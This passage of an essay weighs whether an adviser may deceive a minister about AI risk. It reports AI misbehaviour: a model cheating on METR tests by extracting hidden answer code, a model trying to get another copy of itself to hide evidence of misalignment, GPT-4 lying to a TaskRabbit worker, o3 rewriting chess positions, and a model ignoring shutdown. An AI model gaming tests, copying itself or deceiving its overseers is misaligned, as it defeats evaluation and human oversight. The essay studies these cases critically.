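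Readers disagree about what Jonas was endorsing. The political theorist Kerry Whiteside thinks his reasoning leads to ecological authoritarianism. Jokubaitis (2021), in *Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization*, also reads him as defending total government control, which liberal democrats could not accept. Marianna Gensabella Furnari calls the noble lie self-contradictory, because it imposes on people a responsibility that ought to arise from their freedom. Dinneen thinks these critics misread the passage. He reads the tyranny and the lie as warnings of what politics will become if people do not restrain themselves in time, and points out that Jonas wanted change "freely if possible, compelled if necessary".

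This reading explains the sentence about the grim truth well, but it doesn't make Jonas a model of candour, because it implies that he described tyranny to frighten his readers into restraint. Dinneen suspects that Jonas was also willing to let politicians blur the line between a worst case and the truth. But nobody in this dispute shows that Jonas preferred lying to candour. He considered lying as a last resort, so he offers little support to an adviser who hasn't yet tried arguing with the minister about her threshold.

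### Acts that are right only if secret

Henry Sidgwick had given a more systematic defence of secrecy a century earlier. As a utilitarian, he thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, a short set of extracts, reprints the famous passage from *The Methods of Ethics*. Sidgwick accepts that people are generally happier if they tell the truth, keep promises and obey the law. Some exceptions would do good, but announcing them might weaken the rules among people who would apply the exceptions badly. He concludes that a utilitarian may be right to do secretly, or recommend privately, what it would be wrong to advocate openly.

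Sidgwick saw that his conclusion, that secrecy can make an act right, applies to itself. If people would misuse the idea once they heard it, utilitarians should keep it secret too. He admitted that ordinary people reject it, and he thought there were strong utilitarian reasons to let them go on doing so.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They think anyone who judges acts by their consequences must accept that some acts are right only if hardly anyone learns of them. The Polish version of the paper, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), works through four cases.

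- **The donor:** Asking people to give away everything they can spare might put them off, so the donor publicly recommends 10 per cent. She gives far more herself, and privately tells a friend who could live up to it to do the same.
- **The interrogator:** An officer teaches a chosen few how to break terrorists psychologically, and orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely.
- **The general:** He quietly spares a deserter who has two small children. If the army knew, it would fight less well.
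- **The surgeon:** He could kill one patient on the operating table and use the organs to save four others, and nobody would suspect him.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the surgeon would act rightly if he were certain of perfect secrecy. They add that real doctors are never certain of this and have weaknesses, so it is probably better to tell them, in private as well as in public, that they should never consider doing the same.

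The minister's adviser most resembles the surgeon, because both are experts who secretly substitute their own calculation for the choice of someone who relies on them. Two of the best-known defenders of secret morality would advise a real person in the surgeon's position against doing this.

They also point out that non-utilitarians have found uses for secrecy. A Catholic textbook of medical ethics advised nurses to tell an anxious, feverish patient that his temperature was normal today, while silently adding "for someone in your condition", a method that works only if the patient doesn't know about it.

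*Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism* (Voiron and Puumala, 2025) discusses a case closer to public campaigning. It starts from the worry that one person's emissions may make no difference to the harm from climate change. If so, someone who looks only at consequences has no reason to skip a pleasant Sunday drive, and when everyone reasons this way the result is very bad. Voiron and Puumala suggest that such a person should publicly promote principles he doesn't believe, for instance that everyone must cut emissions whether or not it makes a difference. They also suggest that he should exaggerate the principles he does hold and avoid criticising false ones that help. They accept that this has drawbacks.

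The campaigner misstates his moral principles but not the climate science. This is a milder deception than the adviser's, because listeners can judge a principle on its merits even if the speaker doesn't believe it. The minister has no similar way to check her adviser's claim that his estimate is 40.

### When a duty gives way

People who reject utilitarianism can also defend deceiving decision-makers about AI risk. According to threshold deontology, we must keep duties such as honesty even when breaking them would do somewhat more good, but we may break them once enough is at stake. A person may lie to save a city, for example, but not to get a slightly better budget through parliament. This fits what most people think about lying to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. An adviser who accepts this view can say that he takes honesty seriously and would lie only when the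 stakes are enormous.

The political theorist Michael Walzer added that the duty remains even when other considerations override it. In his 1973 essay on "dirty hands", a leader orders the torture of a captured rebel who knows where bombs are hidden in a city. Walzer thinks the leader may be right to give the order but has still done wrong and ought to feel guilty. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he applied a similar idea to Britain's bombing of German cities. He argued that the rule against attacking civilians was overridden while a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had no other effective way to fight back, a situation he called a supreme emergency.

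The adviser can use this to make a powerful argument. Human extinction would be worse than a Nazi victory, and giving a false estimate is a much smaller wrong than bombing families in their homes. If a supreme emergency could excuse the bombing, a greater one could presumably excuse the lie.

But a rule that permits lying only when enough lives are at stake may restrain no one when the stakes are this large. With eight billion lives at risk, a lie that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 people in expectation. If the threshold is a thousand lives, the rule permits the adviser to lie in nearly every conversation he has about AI, even with a journalist or a junior clerk, because almost any of them might matter that much. A defender could reply that tiny and speculative probabilities shouldn't count towards the threshold. That restriction is sensible, but the adviser's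 belief that his lie would lower the risk by a full percentage point is speculative too.

### An unfair contest

A more practical argument is that the other side already lies. Suppose lobbyists who privately fear a catastrophe tell the minister every week that the risk is negligible. If the adviser honestly reports 10 per cent, she may settle on a figure between his and theirs, which would be too low. A well-judged exaggeration might bring her closer to the truth.

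This would justify less than the adviser wants. An exaggeration that exactly cancelled the lobbyists' distortion would leave her estimate at 10, and she would still grant the licence. He says 40 to push her estimate past 30, so he is overriding her judgement about acceptable risk as well as correcting the distortion.

A public scandal about false figures would probably hurt a warning movement more than an industry. Where companies may build what they like until a government acts, they benefit if legislators decide that everyone is lying and do nothing, while people who want the government to act need legislators to believe them.

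### Who defends deception about AI

Few people argue in print for deceiving decision-makers about AI. This doesn't show that few people do it, since anyone who accepted Sidgwick's reasoning would have a reason not to publish the argument.

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to someone who was proud to belong to a community with high standards of integrity and honour. He said that AI safety had no particular claim to either. Asked to compare it with nine other groups, including political parties, religions, university departments and large corporations, he guessed that people are more likely to meet someone actively plotting to mislead them in the AI safety community than in almost any of the others. He thought only the leading AI companies and the US military called for more wariness. He noted that about half of the AI safety community works for the leading AI companies,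 so the rankings of those two groups are closely connected.

Habryka was talking about deliberate effort more than the number of false statements. He said members of most groups may repeat falsehoods but seldom make detailed plans to change what other people believe. He thought people in AI safety routinely make such plans, are good at it, and often accept a naive consequentialism that permits it. One of his examples was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after funding projects in the field.

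Others in the discussion denied Habryka's claim. One person with ten years in the community said they had never seen anyone make such plans. Their organisation tested its explanations of AI risk on volunteers and rewrote whatever confused them, but was strict about stating its real beliefs and uncertainties. Habryka answered that this testing was roughly what he had in mind, but that most people do it without being as strict. He suspected that the commenter avoided the worst circles and was defining the community too narrowly. A member of another group thought the claim was badly wrong, and Habryka agreed that that group did very little of what he was describing.

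Habryka's claim is an insider's guess, not a count of cases, and it depends heavily on who belongs to the community. If the AI companies and FTX are included, the claim is easier to believe but we learn less from it about the people who brief ministers. It is poor evidence that people in AI safety deceive others more than political parties do, but better evidence that the argument from stakes has some influence on people who would not defend it in public, because Habryka has spent years among them and gains nothing obvious by saying so.

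### Replies on secrecy

Brad Hooker rejects secret morality, although he also judges moral rules by their consequences. He thinks an act is right if it follows the code of rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted it. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), his reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, he holds that these rules must be suitable for parents to teach and for people to use to justify themselves to one another. A permission that works only while secret therefore cannot belong to the code. Hooker can admit that a secret lie would do the most good and still call it wrong.

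De Lazari-Radek and Singer had noticed a weakness in this position. Hooker's code also tells people to prevent disasters, and that rule might allow the adviser to lie. But the rule would be public, and a minister who knew that advisers may lie to prevent disasters would discount whatever they told her about disasters, the subject on which she most needs to believe them.

Eggleston (2013) argues in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* that nobody can rule out secret morality in advance. Requiring a moral theory to be fit for everyone to accept, he says, assumes that the results of teaching it don't decide whether people should be taught it, which utilitarians deny. He also considers theories that, like ordinary morality, require people to avert disasters when they can do so with little sacrifice. If the only way to avert a disaster would also cause everyone to stop believing such a theory,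 the theory would require that act and therefore its own disappearance. Eggleston makes a similar case against Kant's theory. Only theories that make their own survival the highest duty escape this argument, and he thinks those are unreasonable.

Eggleston admits that such situations are unlikely, but he only needs to show that they are possible. He thereby refutes the claim that morality could never require secrecy. The adviser has the harder task of showing that his own meeting with the minister is one of the rare occasions when morality requires secrecy.

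Michael Cholbi agrees with defenders of secret morality that calling it deceptive or elitist doesn't refute it, since consequentialists can answer that deception and elitism are acceptable when they do the most good. He objects that secrecy loses evidence. Every moral theory places burdens on people, and we can't tell how heavy those burdens are without hearing from the people who bear them. These people can be mistaken, as Scrooge was when he found ordinary decency too demanding, but a theorist who never asks them knows less than he should. Since their answers could count against any part of the theory, Cholbi concludes that the theorist must show them all of it.

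This last step is doubtful, because a secretive utilitarian could ask people about their burdens without telling them why. But the point about evidence applies well to the adviser. He has decided that stopping the run is worth the burdens it imposes. A patient waiting for a treatment that AI might discover knows things about those burdens that he doesn't, and a minister who has met such patients may know them too. She could tell him if he argued openly for a lower threshold, but she has no occasion to when he gives her a false number.

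Cholbi also responds to Eggleston's imagined disaster. People who all accept a theory could openly agree that some of them should set it aside in an emergency, just as a constitution can let a president suspend parts of it in a crisis. A parliament might similarly decide in advance what officials may conceal during a war, but the minister's parliament has given her adviser no such permission.

People who defend useful deception also give others reason to doubt them. Singer first became known for arguing that well-off people should give away far more than they do, and later recommended a target of around 10 per cent of income. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Bryan Caplan, the economist who debated Estlund, suspects that Singer conceals what he thinks utilitarianism demands because the truth would put people off, and says that the paper on secrecy strongly confirmed this suspicion. Caplan may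 be unfair, because Singer had written openly in 2002 that people should advocate a less demanding morality if that did more good. But asking Singer would not help Caplan much, because someone who believes in useful concealment would give the same reassuring answer whether or not it was true. Every minister would have the same reason to doubt an adviser known for accepting the argument from stakes, even if he had never lied to any of them.

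### Imminent danger and last resort

Walzer allows his exception only if the danger is imminent and leaders have no other way to avert it. He thought Britain met these conditions early in the war but not later, when it kept bombing even though Germany was losing. A danger can therefore stop being an emergency even if the harm it threatens is just as great.

People disagree about whether misalignment risk is imminent. Soares, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50 per cent, could reasonably say that it is. The adviser's colleague who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent would not. Anyone could see the German army in France, but the adviser has to rely on a forecast that equally well-informed people reject. If he deceived the decision-maker, he would be deciding on his own that there is an emergency and hiding that decision from the person entitled to make it.

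He is even further from having run out of alternatives to deception. He can argue with the minister about her threshold, ask her to hear from the colleague who says 50, urge her to publish the estimates, or resign and campaign. Some of these may fail, but he can't claim that candour never works, because legislators have already proposed a ban on superintelligence after hearing the argument made openly.

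Walzer also wanted leaders with dirty hands, those who do wrong for good reasons, to acknowledge the wrong and, ideally, accept punishment. This would limit how often they lied, because someone who expects to answer for a lie will tell it only if he thinks it worth the penalty. An adviser whose lie works only if nobody ever learns of it can't give the minister or the public a chance to judge him, even if he feels guilty in private.

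### The break-even sum

So far the argument has taken for granted that the lie would help. Suppose it adds g percentage points to the chance of averting catastrophe if nobody discovers it, and takes away c points if somebody does, because officials then stop believing warnings about AI. If d is the chance of discovery, the lie does more good than harm only when

(1 − d) × g > d × c, or d < g / (g + c).

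Suppose g is 1 and c is 5. Both figures are invented, but it seems reasonable to make c larger, since one lie influences one decision while a scandal could affect many. The lie then does more good than harm on average only if the chance of discovery is less than 1 in 6. The average result is a gain of 0.4 points if that chance is 1 in 10, and a loss of 0.5 points if it is 1 in 4.

The size of the catastrophe doesn't change this result, so a lie with a 1 in 4 chance of discovery has a larger expected loss than gain whether the danger is to a village or to the whole world. If L measures how bad the catastrophe would be, L multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels out when we compare them.

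Stakes do matter when we weigh the lie against the duty of honesty. Give the wrong of lying a fixed weight, W. The lie is then justified only if

((1 − d) × g − d × c) × L > W.

If the expression multiplied by L is positive, a large enough catastrophe will outweigh any fixed W, as threshold deontologists say. If it is negative, raising L only makes the lie worse. With eight billion lives at stake and a 1 in 4 chance of discovery, the lost half-point means 40 million expected deaths. Someone who says the stakes are too high for scruples has shown at most that W is small by comparison. He still has to show that the lie would work, and the size of the stakes is no evidence of that.

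The calculation so far compares lying with saying nothing, which overstates the case for lying. Suppose the adviser could add half a point by arguing honestly for a lower threshold. Lying would then have to add more than half a point on average, so the chance of discovery would have to be below 1 in 12.

His chance of being caught is probably not that low. He has colleagues who know what he really thinks, and he has probably written 10 per cent in an email or said it at a conference. The minister may ask another expert about the figure, and the company whose licence she refuses has a strong reason to investigate. If the run stays forbidden for ten years, he may have to keep the lie hidden all that time. Others may be lying too, a complication that formal models of exaggeration address.

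A defender of deception could dispute the numbers. If exposure would do only as much harm as the lie does good, the break-even chance of exposure rises to 1 in 2, and if the decision can't be reversed, exposure may come too late to undo it. So the calculation doesn't prove that lying is never worthwhile, but it does show which facts the adviser would need to know. He has to estimate all of them himself while hoping for a particular answer.

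### Judging oneself the exception

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, rates the stakes as highly as anyone, yet he argued against this kind of reasoning in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He thinks people evolved to be easily convinced that they should seize power for everyone's good, whether or not it is true, because those who sincerely believed this in small tribes often benefited. He concludes that people who know they tend to think this way should refuse to cheat for the good of the tribe, even when careful thought seems to favor it. The words "Among Humans" in the title leave open that a mind without this bias could reason differently.

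The evolutionary story is hard to test, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Suppose an adviser considers lying in 1,000 situations. Lying is justified in 10 of them, and he recognises all 10, but he also wrongly feels justified in a tenth of the other 990, which is 99 more. He then feels justified 109 times and is right in 10 of them, or about 9 per cent. If real exceptions are rare, even a fairly good judge who thinks he has found one will usually be wrong. Bok's demand that a liar justify himself to people of all allegiances is one way to catch such mistakes, but someone who needs secrecy cannot meet it.

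The bias may also affect his estimate of the danger. One participant in the discussion of Habryka's claim thought Habryka had underrated self-deception, because people gradually stop questioning claims they find useful. An adviser who says 40 for a year, and sees that it works, may come to believe it and lose the accurate estimate that was supposed to justify the lie.

Paul Christiano, whom Leahy and Alfour later accused of keeping silent, proposed a rule for people who want to judge acts by their results without becoming untrustworthy. In *Integrity for Consequentialists* (2016), he suggests weighing the consequences of each option as usual, but pretending that choosing an option makes everyone know you are the kind of person who would choose it. If the adviser applies this rule, he must imagine a minister who knows that he says 40 when he thinks 10. She would divide his figure by four,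 grant the licence, and trust him less about everything else.

In the break-even sum, Christiano's rule sets the chance of discovery at 1. People do get away with lies, but ministers and colleagues form opinions about who is trustworthy long before they catch anyone, so an adviser who is willing to lie under enough pressure may lose some of their trust without ever learning why. The rule still permits some lies. One may mislead the murderer at the door, for example, because it does no harm if murderers know that decent people will lie to them.

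Some of the case for deception still holds. Suppose an engineer learns that the head of her company will tonight release a system that has already tried to copy itself onto outside computers. He has ignored her warnings, and the regulator's office is closed until morning. She lies and tells him that the servers have failed. In the morning she tells the regulator what he planned and what she did. The danger is hours away when she lies, and she has already tried telling the truth. Her lie has to last only one night, and she uses the time to bring the decision to someone with a better right to make it. Many people would think she acted well, and few would object if reckless company heads knew that their engineers might do the same.

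The minister's adviser shares her fear, but his situation differs from hers in most other ways. He can still make honest arguments, he may have to keep up his lie for years, and he is using it to keep the decision from the person who has the right to make it.

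## Whether information can be given without steering

The objections to deceiving the minister assume that her adviser could inform her instead. A sceptic who thinks "informing" is only a polite name for steering would reject that assumption.

1. Every report leaves most things out and puts the rest in some order, and these choices affect what the reader decides.
2. To call evidence strong enough to report, an expert must judge how bad each kind of mistake would be, and that is a judgement about values.
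3. Full openness doesn't solve the problem, because a reader with false ideas about how science works may come away with a less accurate picture.

The reply to the first step, using the example of the crowded subway car, was that an adviser who can't avoid influencing the minister can still choose his words to give her a true picture. The other two steps cast doubt on this reply, because they imply that values have already shaped the picture before he chooses his words, and that he may not be able to correct this by explaining to her how they shaped it.

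### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the second step famous in 1953. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is good enough. Rudner thought that how much evidence is enough should depend on how serious a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

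Suppose a tester must decide whether to report that a model deceives people. Like the minister, the tester can find a break-even point. If a false alarm would do harm F and missing a real problem would do harm M, reporting makes sense when the chance that the problem is real is above F / (F + M). A tester who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm will report when that chance is above 10 per cent, and one who thinks they are equally bad will report only when it is above 50 per cent. Both may have read the same transcripts, but a minister who reads only "this model deceives people" can't tell which tester wrote it.

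Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they can state probabilities and let others decide what to do, as the adviser does when he says "10 per cent" instead of "dangerous". But Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who states a probability is also accepting the claim that this probability is right.

In 2000 Heather Douglas added that value judgements affect earlier stages of research. One of her examples was a set of slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists disagreed about which slides showed tumours. Someone who fears poisoning the public more than needless regulation has a reason to count a borderline slide as a tumour. These decisions affect the final estimate of dioxin's danger, but a reader who sees only the estimate won't know about them.

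Douglas later distinguished between letting values influence how much evidence is enough, which she thinks is unavoidable, and treating values as evidence, which she rejects. The adviser may therefore mention a worrying test result that a more optimistic colleague would leave out as too uncertain, but he may not raise his estimate because a higher one would be useful.

### When openness misleads

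In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John argued that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. According to Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, John reasons that people who learn from a scientific body assume that its claims meet scientific standards, and that they should believe claims that do. Climate sceptics usually reject the first assumption because they think the scientists have political or financial motives. John worries that people use a naive picture of science to judge whether claims meet scientific standards, so seeing how scientists really work can destroy trust that was deserved.

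The main example in Moore (2018), *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, is the theft of climate scientists' emails in 2009. Moore quotes one scientist who promised to keep two papers out of a major report "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is!" Another email describes using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Moore thinks that on closer inspection these remarks showed nothing like fraud, although they sound damning.

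John concludes that scientists may sometimes "well-lead" the public, that is, lead people to true beliefs by hiding complications or giving a more precise figure than the evidence supports. Moore says this is already common. He quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says his colleagues disagree about trade agreements in seminars but leave out the caveats in public to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians".

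John accepts that honesty should be the default, and he would forbid "wishful speaking", which suggests letting one's wishes decide what one asserts. So his argument doesn't support an adviser who wants to say 40 per cent, because that would lead the minister away from what the adviser believes. It might support one who wants to say "10 per cent" and leave out the range from 1 to 50, for fear that the minister will take the disagreement to mean nobody knows anything.

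But well-leading requires an established truth to lead people to. Climate scientists have a consensus on the main facts, whereas well-informed people's estimates of misalignment risk differ by a factor of 50. The minister has a false belief if she doesn't know about this disagreement. If the adviser left out the range, he would be presenting his own opinion as the state of the science.

Moore also objects that well-leading fails if people find out about it, and that it works only on people who already trust the speaker. Figdor argues that sincerity, transparency and honesty matter most for institutions that people don't automatically defer to. AI evaluators are probably in this position, since most are new and many people have never heard of them. Kelsall also rejects John's view in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*.

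*Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad, but it recommends teaching people that science is fallible rather than lying to them. Moore has a quicker remedy, which is that people can get help judging experts. During the AIDS epidemic, the activist group ACT UP learned enough about clinical trials to challenge the researchers on behalf of patients. After the climate emails leaked, members of parliament held an inquiry. The minister could similarly ask an official who understands AI testing to check the adviser's work.

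### Three figures for one model

METR's attempt to measure an OpenAI model in June 2026 illustrates the sceptic's argument. METR estimates a model's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep running.

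GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the cheating.

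| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | What a minister might conclude from this figure alone |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | AI has not become more capable |
| As missing data | 71 hours | AI has improved a great deal |
| As success | More than 270 hours | AI has made an enormous leap |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a score of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. A minister who saw only this figure might consider a licence to build on GPT-5.6 Sol routine. She wouldn't know that cheating had lowered the model's score, though someone worried about misalignment would want to know that it tends to break rules.

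By contrast, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, which might frighten her into refusing. This scoring makes some sense if she wants to know what a model could achieve when nobody enforces the rules. But a model that finds the answer in a hidden file hasn't shown that it can do seven weeks of work.

The middle figure may be the most misleading of the three, although it looks like a sensible compromise. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Even the lowest estimate has an interval of 5 to 40 hours.

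METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. It judged overall, from the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI, that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It didn't believe the model could fully automate AI research. A minister who reads why the estimates differ by a factor of 24 is less likely to think METR incompetent, which is a worry John might have.

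METR also disclosed that OpenAI had reviewed the post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR's interpretation is easier to dispute than its figures. It found the overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it and would probably notice worse tendencies too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. Another evaluator could describe the same incidents as simply alarming. But METR gives its reasons, so readers who find them unconvincing can still use the facts without being reassured.

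### Apes, chatbots and the word "scheming"

Researchers can also steer readers through the words they use to describe a result. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reviews studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. It compares these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

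A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words creatively. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a repetitive demand for an orange, and that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

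Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research often repeats the mistakes of ape-language research. They say it relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind so that he would solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, models gave wrong answers after researchers told them to, which we would also expect from models that simply follow instructions.

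They also point out how much the cover story matters. Researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and then tell it to shut down, and sometimes it carries on. Nobody would be frightened if a model wavered in the same way between conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. They do accept some of the evidence, for instance that OpenAI's o3 often cheated at chess, trying to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games.

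Summerfield and colleagues answer several likely objections. One is that anecdotes are enough when the worst case is so bad. They reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and we have to see whether it happens again. They partly accept that AI changes too fast for researchers to run every control, but think the field has favoured speed too much.

They also reject the idea that researchers should accept any kind of data as evidence of scheming because scheming could be catastrophic. This seems to conflict with Rudner, who thought the standard of evidence should depend on the stakes. The conflict mostly disappears if we separate how strong the evidence is from how strong it must be before somebody acts. A head teacher may evacuate a school after an anonymous bomb threat without believing there is probably a bomb. Likewise, a minister may act on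 weak evidence of scheming, but her adviser should tell her it is weak.

METR's evaluation meets some of these criticisms. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks without a story about blackmail or shutdown to encourage it. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. However, METR warns that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Cheating on a test also does not amount to secretly pursuing a long-term goal. An adviser in 2026 can therefore report misbehaviour with more confidence than Summerfield and colleagues thought justified in 2025, but should be careful about calling it scheming.

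### Starting from the minister's decision

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff has spent much of his career on a practical alternative to persuasion. In a 2020 interview, *Baruch Fischhoff*, he recalls that in the 1970s companies promoting nuclear power and biotechnology approached him and his colleagues. The companies thought the public feared their technologies because it didn't understand them, and they wanted the psychologists to do something about it.

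In what Fischhoff calls nonpersuasive communication, the speaker starts with the choice that the listener faces. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* describes how he selects facts, by comparing people's decisions with what they already believe and supplying whatever is missing or misunderstood. The speaker then tests the message on people to see what they take from it. This approach also helps the speaker, because people reject facts that they think someone has filtered to manipulate them. *Risk Perception and Communication, Plugged‐In* reports that Fischhoff also warned against using risk communication to "paper over situations where people are getting a bad deal". Many practitioners still treat risk communication as a way to correct or persuade the public.

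Fischhoff's method gives the adviser a reason for selecting some facts that is independent of the result he wants. The minister will refuse the licence if the chance of catastrophe is above 30 per cent, so she needs to know who puts it above that and why. She also needs to know the downsides of refusing, even though knowing them may make her less likely to refuse.

Brown (2024), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, uses a similar idea to answer the first step of the sceptic's argument. People who inform others also have to choose what to include, but they choose what they think the listener would find relevant, given the listener's values, while persuaders choose whatever will produce the result they want. Brown calls persuasion "sneaky" when it looks like balanced information.

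She gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25 per cent and carries a 0.1 per cent risk of liver injury. Both figures may be true, but the first is a proportion of the patient's existing risk, while the second is an absolute risk. If 2 in 100 patients would otherwise have a heart attack, the drug lowers that to 1.5 in 100. The fair comparison is between a benefit of 0.5 percentage points and a harm of 0.1, which makes the drug look good but much less impressive. Neither presentation is neutral, but patients can compare the benefit with the harm only when both are given as absolute risks.

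Brown allows that persuasion might be justified in an emergency, especially when other people would suffer from the listener's choice. If the adviser argues that AI is such a case, his argument would at most support persuading the minister, which he can do openly by telling her that he wants her to refuse.

Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer propose five principles in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (2014): honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. They think some of these matter in themselves, while others are only useful and may give way when the principles conflict. Their example is the 2007 report of the UN's climate panel. Because scientists were uncertain how fast the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets might break up, the panel published incomplete projections of sea-level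 rise, which could lead some readers to underestimate the danger. So an expert who leaves out whatever is too uncertain to measure can mislead people, even when acting out of caution.

Experts from many countries, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, write the International AI Safety Report for governments. They summarise the evidence without recommending policy, so governments that want different policies can use the same account of the facts. The experts still have to decide what to include, and panels can have incentives to withhold findings. A summary of the evidence also gives a minister only part of what she needs to make a decision. Dietz, in *Bringing values and deliberation to science communication*, points out that decisions always involve values as well as facts, and recommends combining scientific analysis with public discussion. An adviser can help a minister think about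 her values without telling her what they should be.

### The briefing rewritten

The adviser opened his first draft with the case of a model that deceived its testers, and he didn't give his estimate until page nine. He now asks the minister what she needs to know and writes one page.

> You told me that you would refuse the licence if the chance of catastrophe were above 30 per cent. I put it at 10 per cent, which leaves a 90 per cent chance of no catastrophe. Well-informed colleagues give figures from 1 to 50 per cent, and we have no past cases to check these figures against. The colleague who says 50 thinks a model could learn to hide its aims from our tests, while the colleague who says 1 thinks developers will find and correct such faults in time. Both have read this page and agree that I have described their views fairly. In one test, a model deceived its testers in 1 run out of 50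 after they had told it to pursue its goal at any cost. I don't know how often it would do so without that instruction. METR could not reliably measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often, but thinks from other evidence that it is not far ahead of the best existing models. I attach METR's three estimates and its explanation of why they differ. Refusing would delay any benefits of the run, including possible medical ones. I know less about these than about the risks, so I suggest asking the health department. Your threshold of 30 per cent means that you count a catastrophe as a little over twice as bad as the benefits are good. If you thought them equal in size, your threshold would be 50 per cent, and if you thought the catastrophe ten times as large, it would be about 9 per cent. I can't settle for you how they compare. I have left out my own view on the licence,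 but I will tell you if you ask.

The adviser should test the page on an official who doesn't follow AI. If the official concludes that most experts say 50, the adviser needs to rewrite the second paragraph. He can also ask whether he would have written the same page if he wanted the minister to grant the licence. The sixth paragraph needed this check because an earlier version mentioned only the threshold of 9, which is just below his own estimate.

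The page is better than the first draft by standards that people on both sides of the licensing question can accept, though it isn't neutral. The minister is less likely to believe something her adviser thinks is false, she has the facts that could change her decision, and she can see where the decision depends on her own values. She may well grant the licence after reading it. If the adviser can't accept that, he can tell her his view and argue for it.

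The sceptic is still partly right. Another honest adviser might begin with the METR evaluation, or leave out the deception test because one run in fifty seemed too little to go on, and the standards above don't show which adviser is right. Each adviser's borderline judgements, including those he doesn't notice making, will also reflect what he fears most. The minister can reduce this problem by hearing from advisers with different fears. But if she has time for only one paragraph, whoever chooses it will have some power over her decision, even if he chooses honestly.

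## What formal models say about exaggerating a danger

The rewritten briefing helps the minister only if she believes it, and she knows that her adviser is more cautious than she is. If she expects him to inflate his figures, she will adjust them downward, and if he expects that, he has a reason to inflate them further. Economists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices in which each person must anticipate what the others will do. They look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

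A model of this kind can show what exaggeration would achieve under certain assumptions, but it can't show that lying is wrong. Its value to the adviser depends on how well those assumptions fit advice about AI.

### An adviser who always wants more caution

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an expert who has information and a listener who must act on it, when the expert can say anything without direct penalty. Thomas Schelling had noticed in 1960 that such talk works differently between people with common interests and people with opposed ones. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Crawford and Sobel wanted to understand the cases in between. The adviser and his minister are one such case, because neither wants a catastrophe but the adviser would give up more to avoid it.

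The model requires a choice that comes in degrees, so suppose the minister is deciding how much precaution to demand of AI companies, on a scale from 0 to 1. She wants the level of precaution to match the risk, which is also measured from 0 to 1. Only the adviser knows the risk. He always wants 0.1 more precaution than she would choose if she knew the risk, and she knows this about him.

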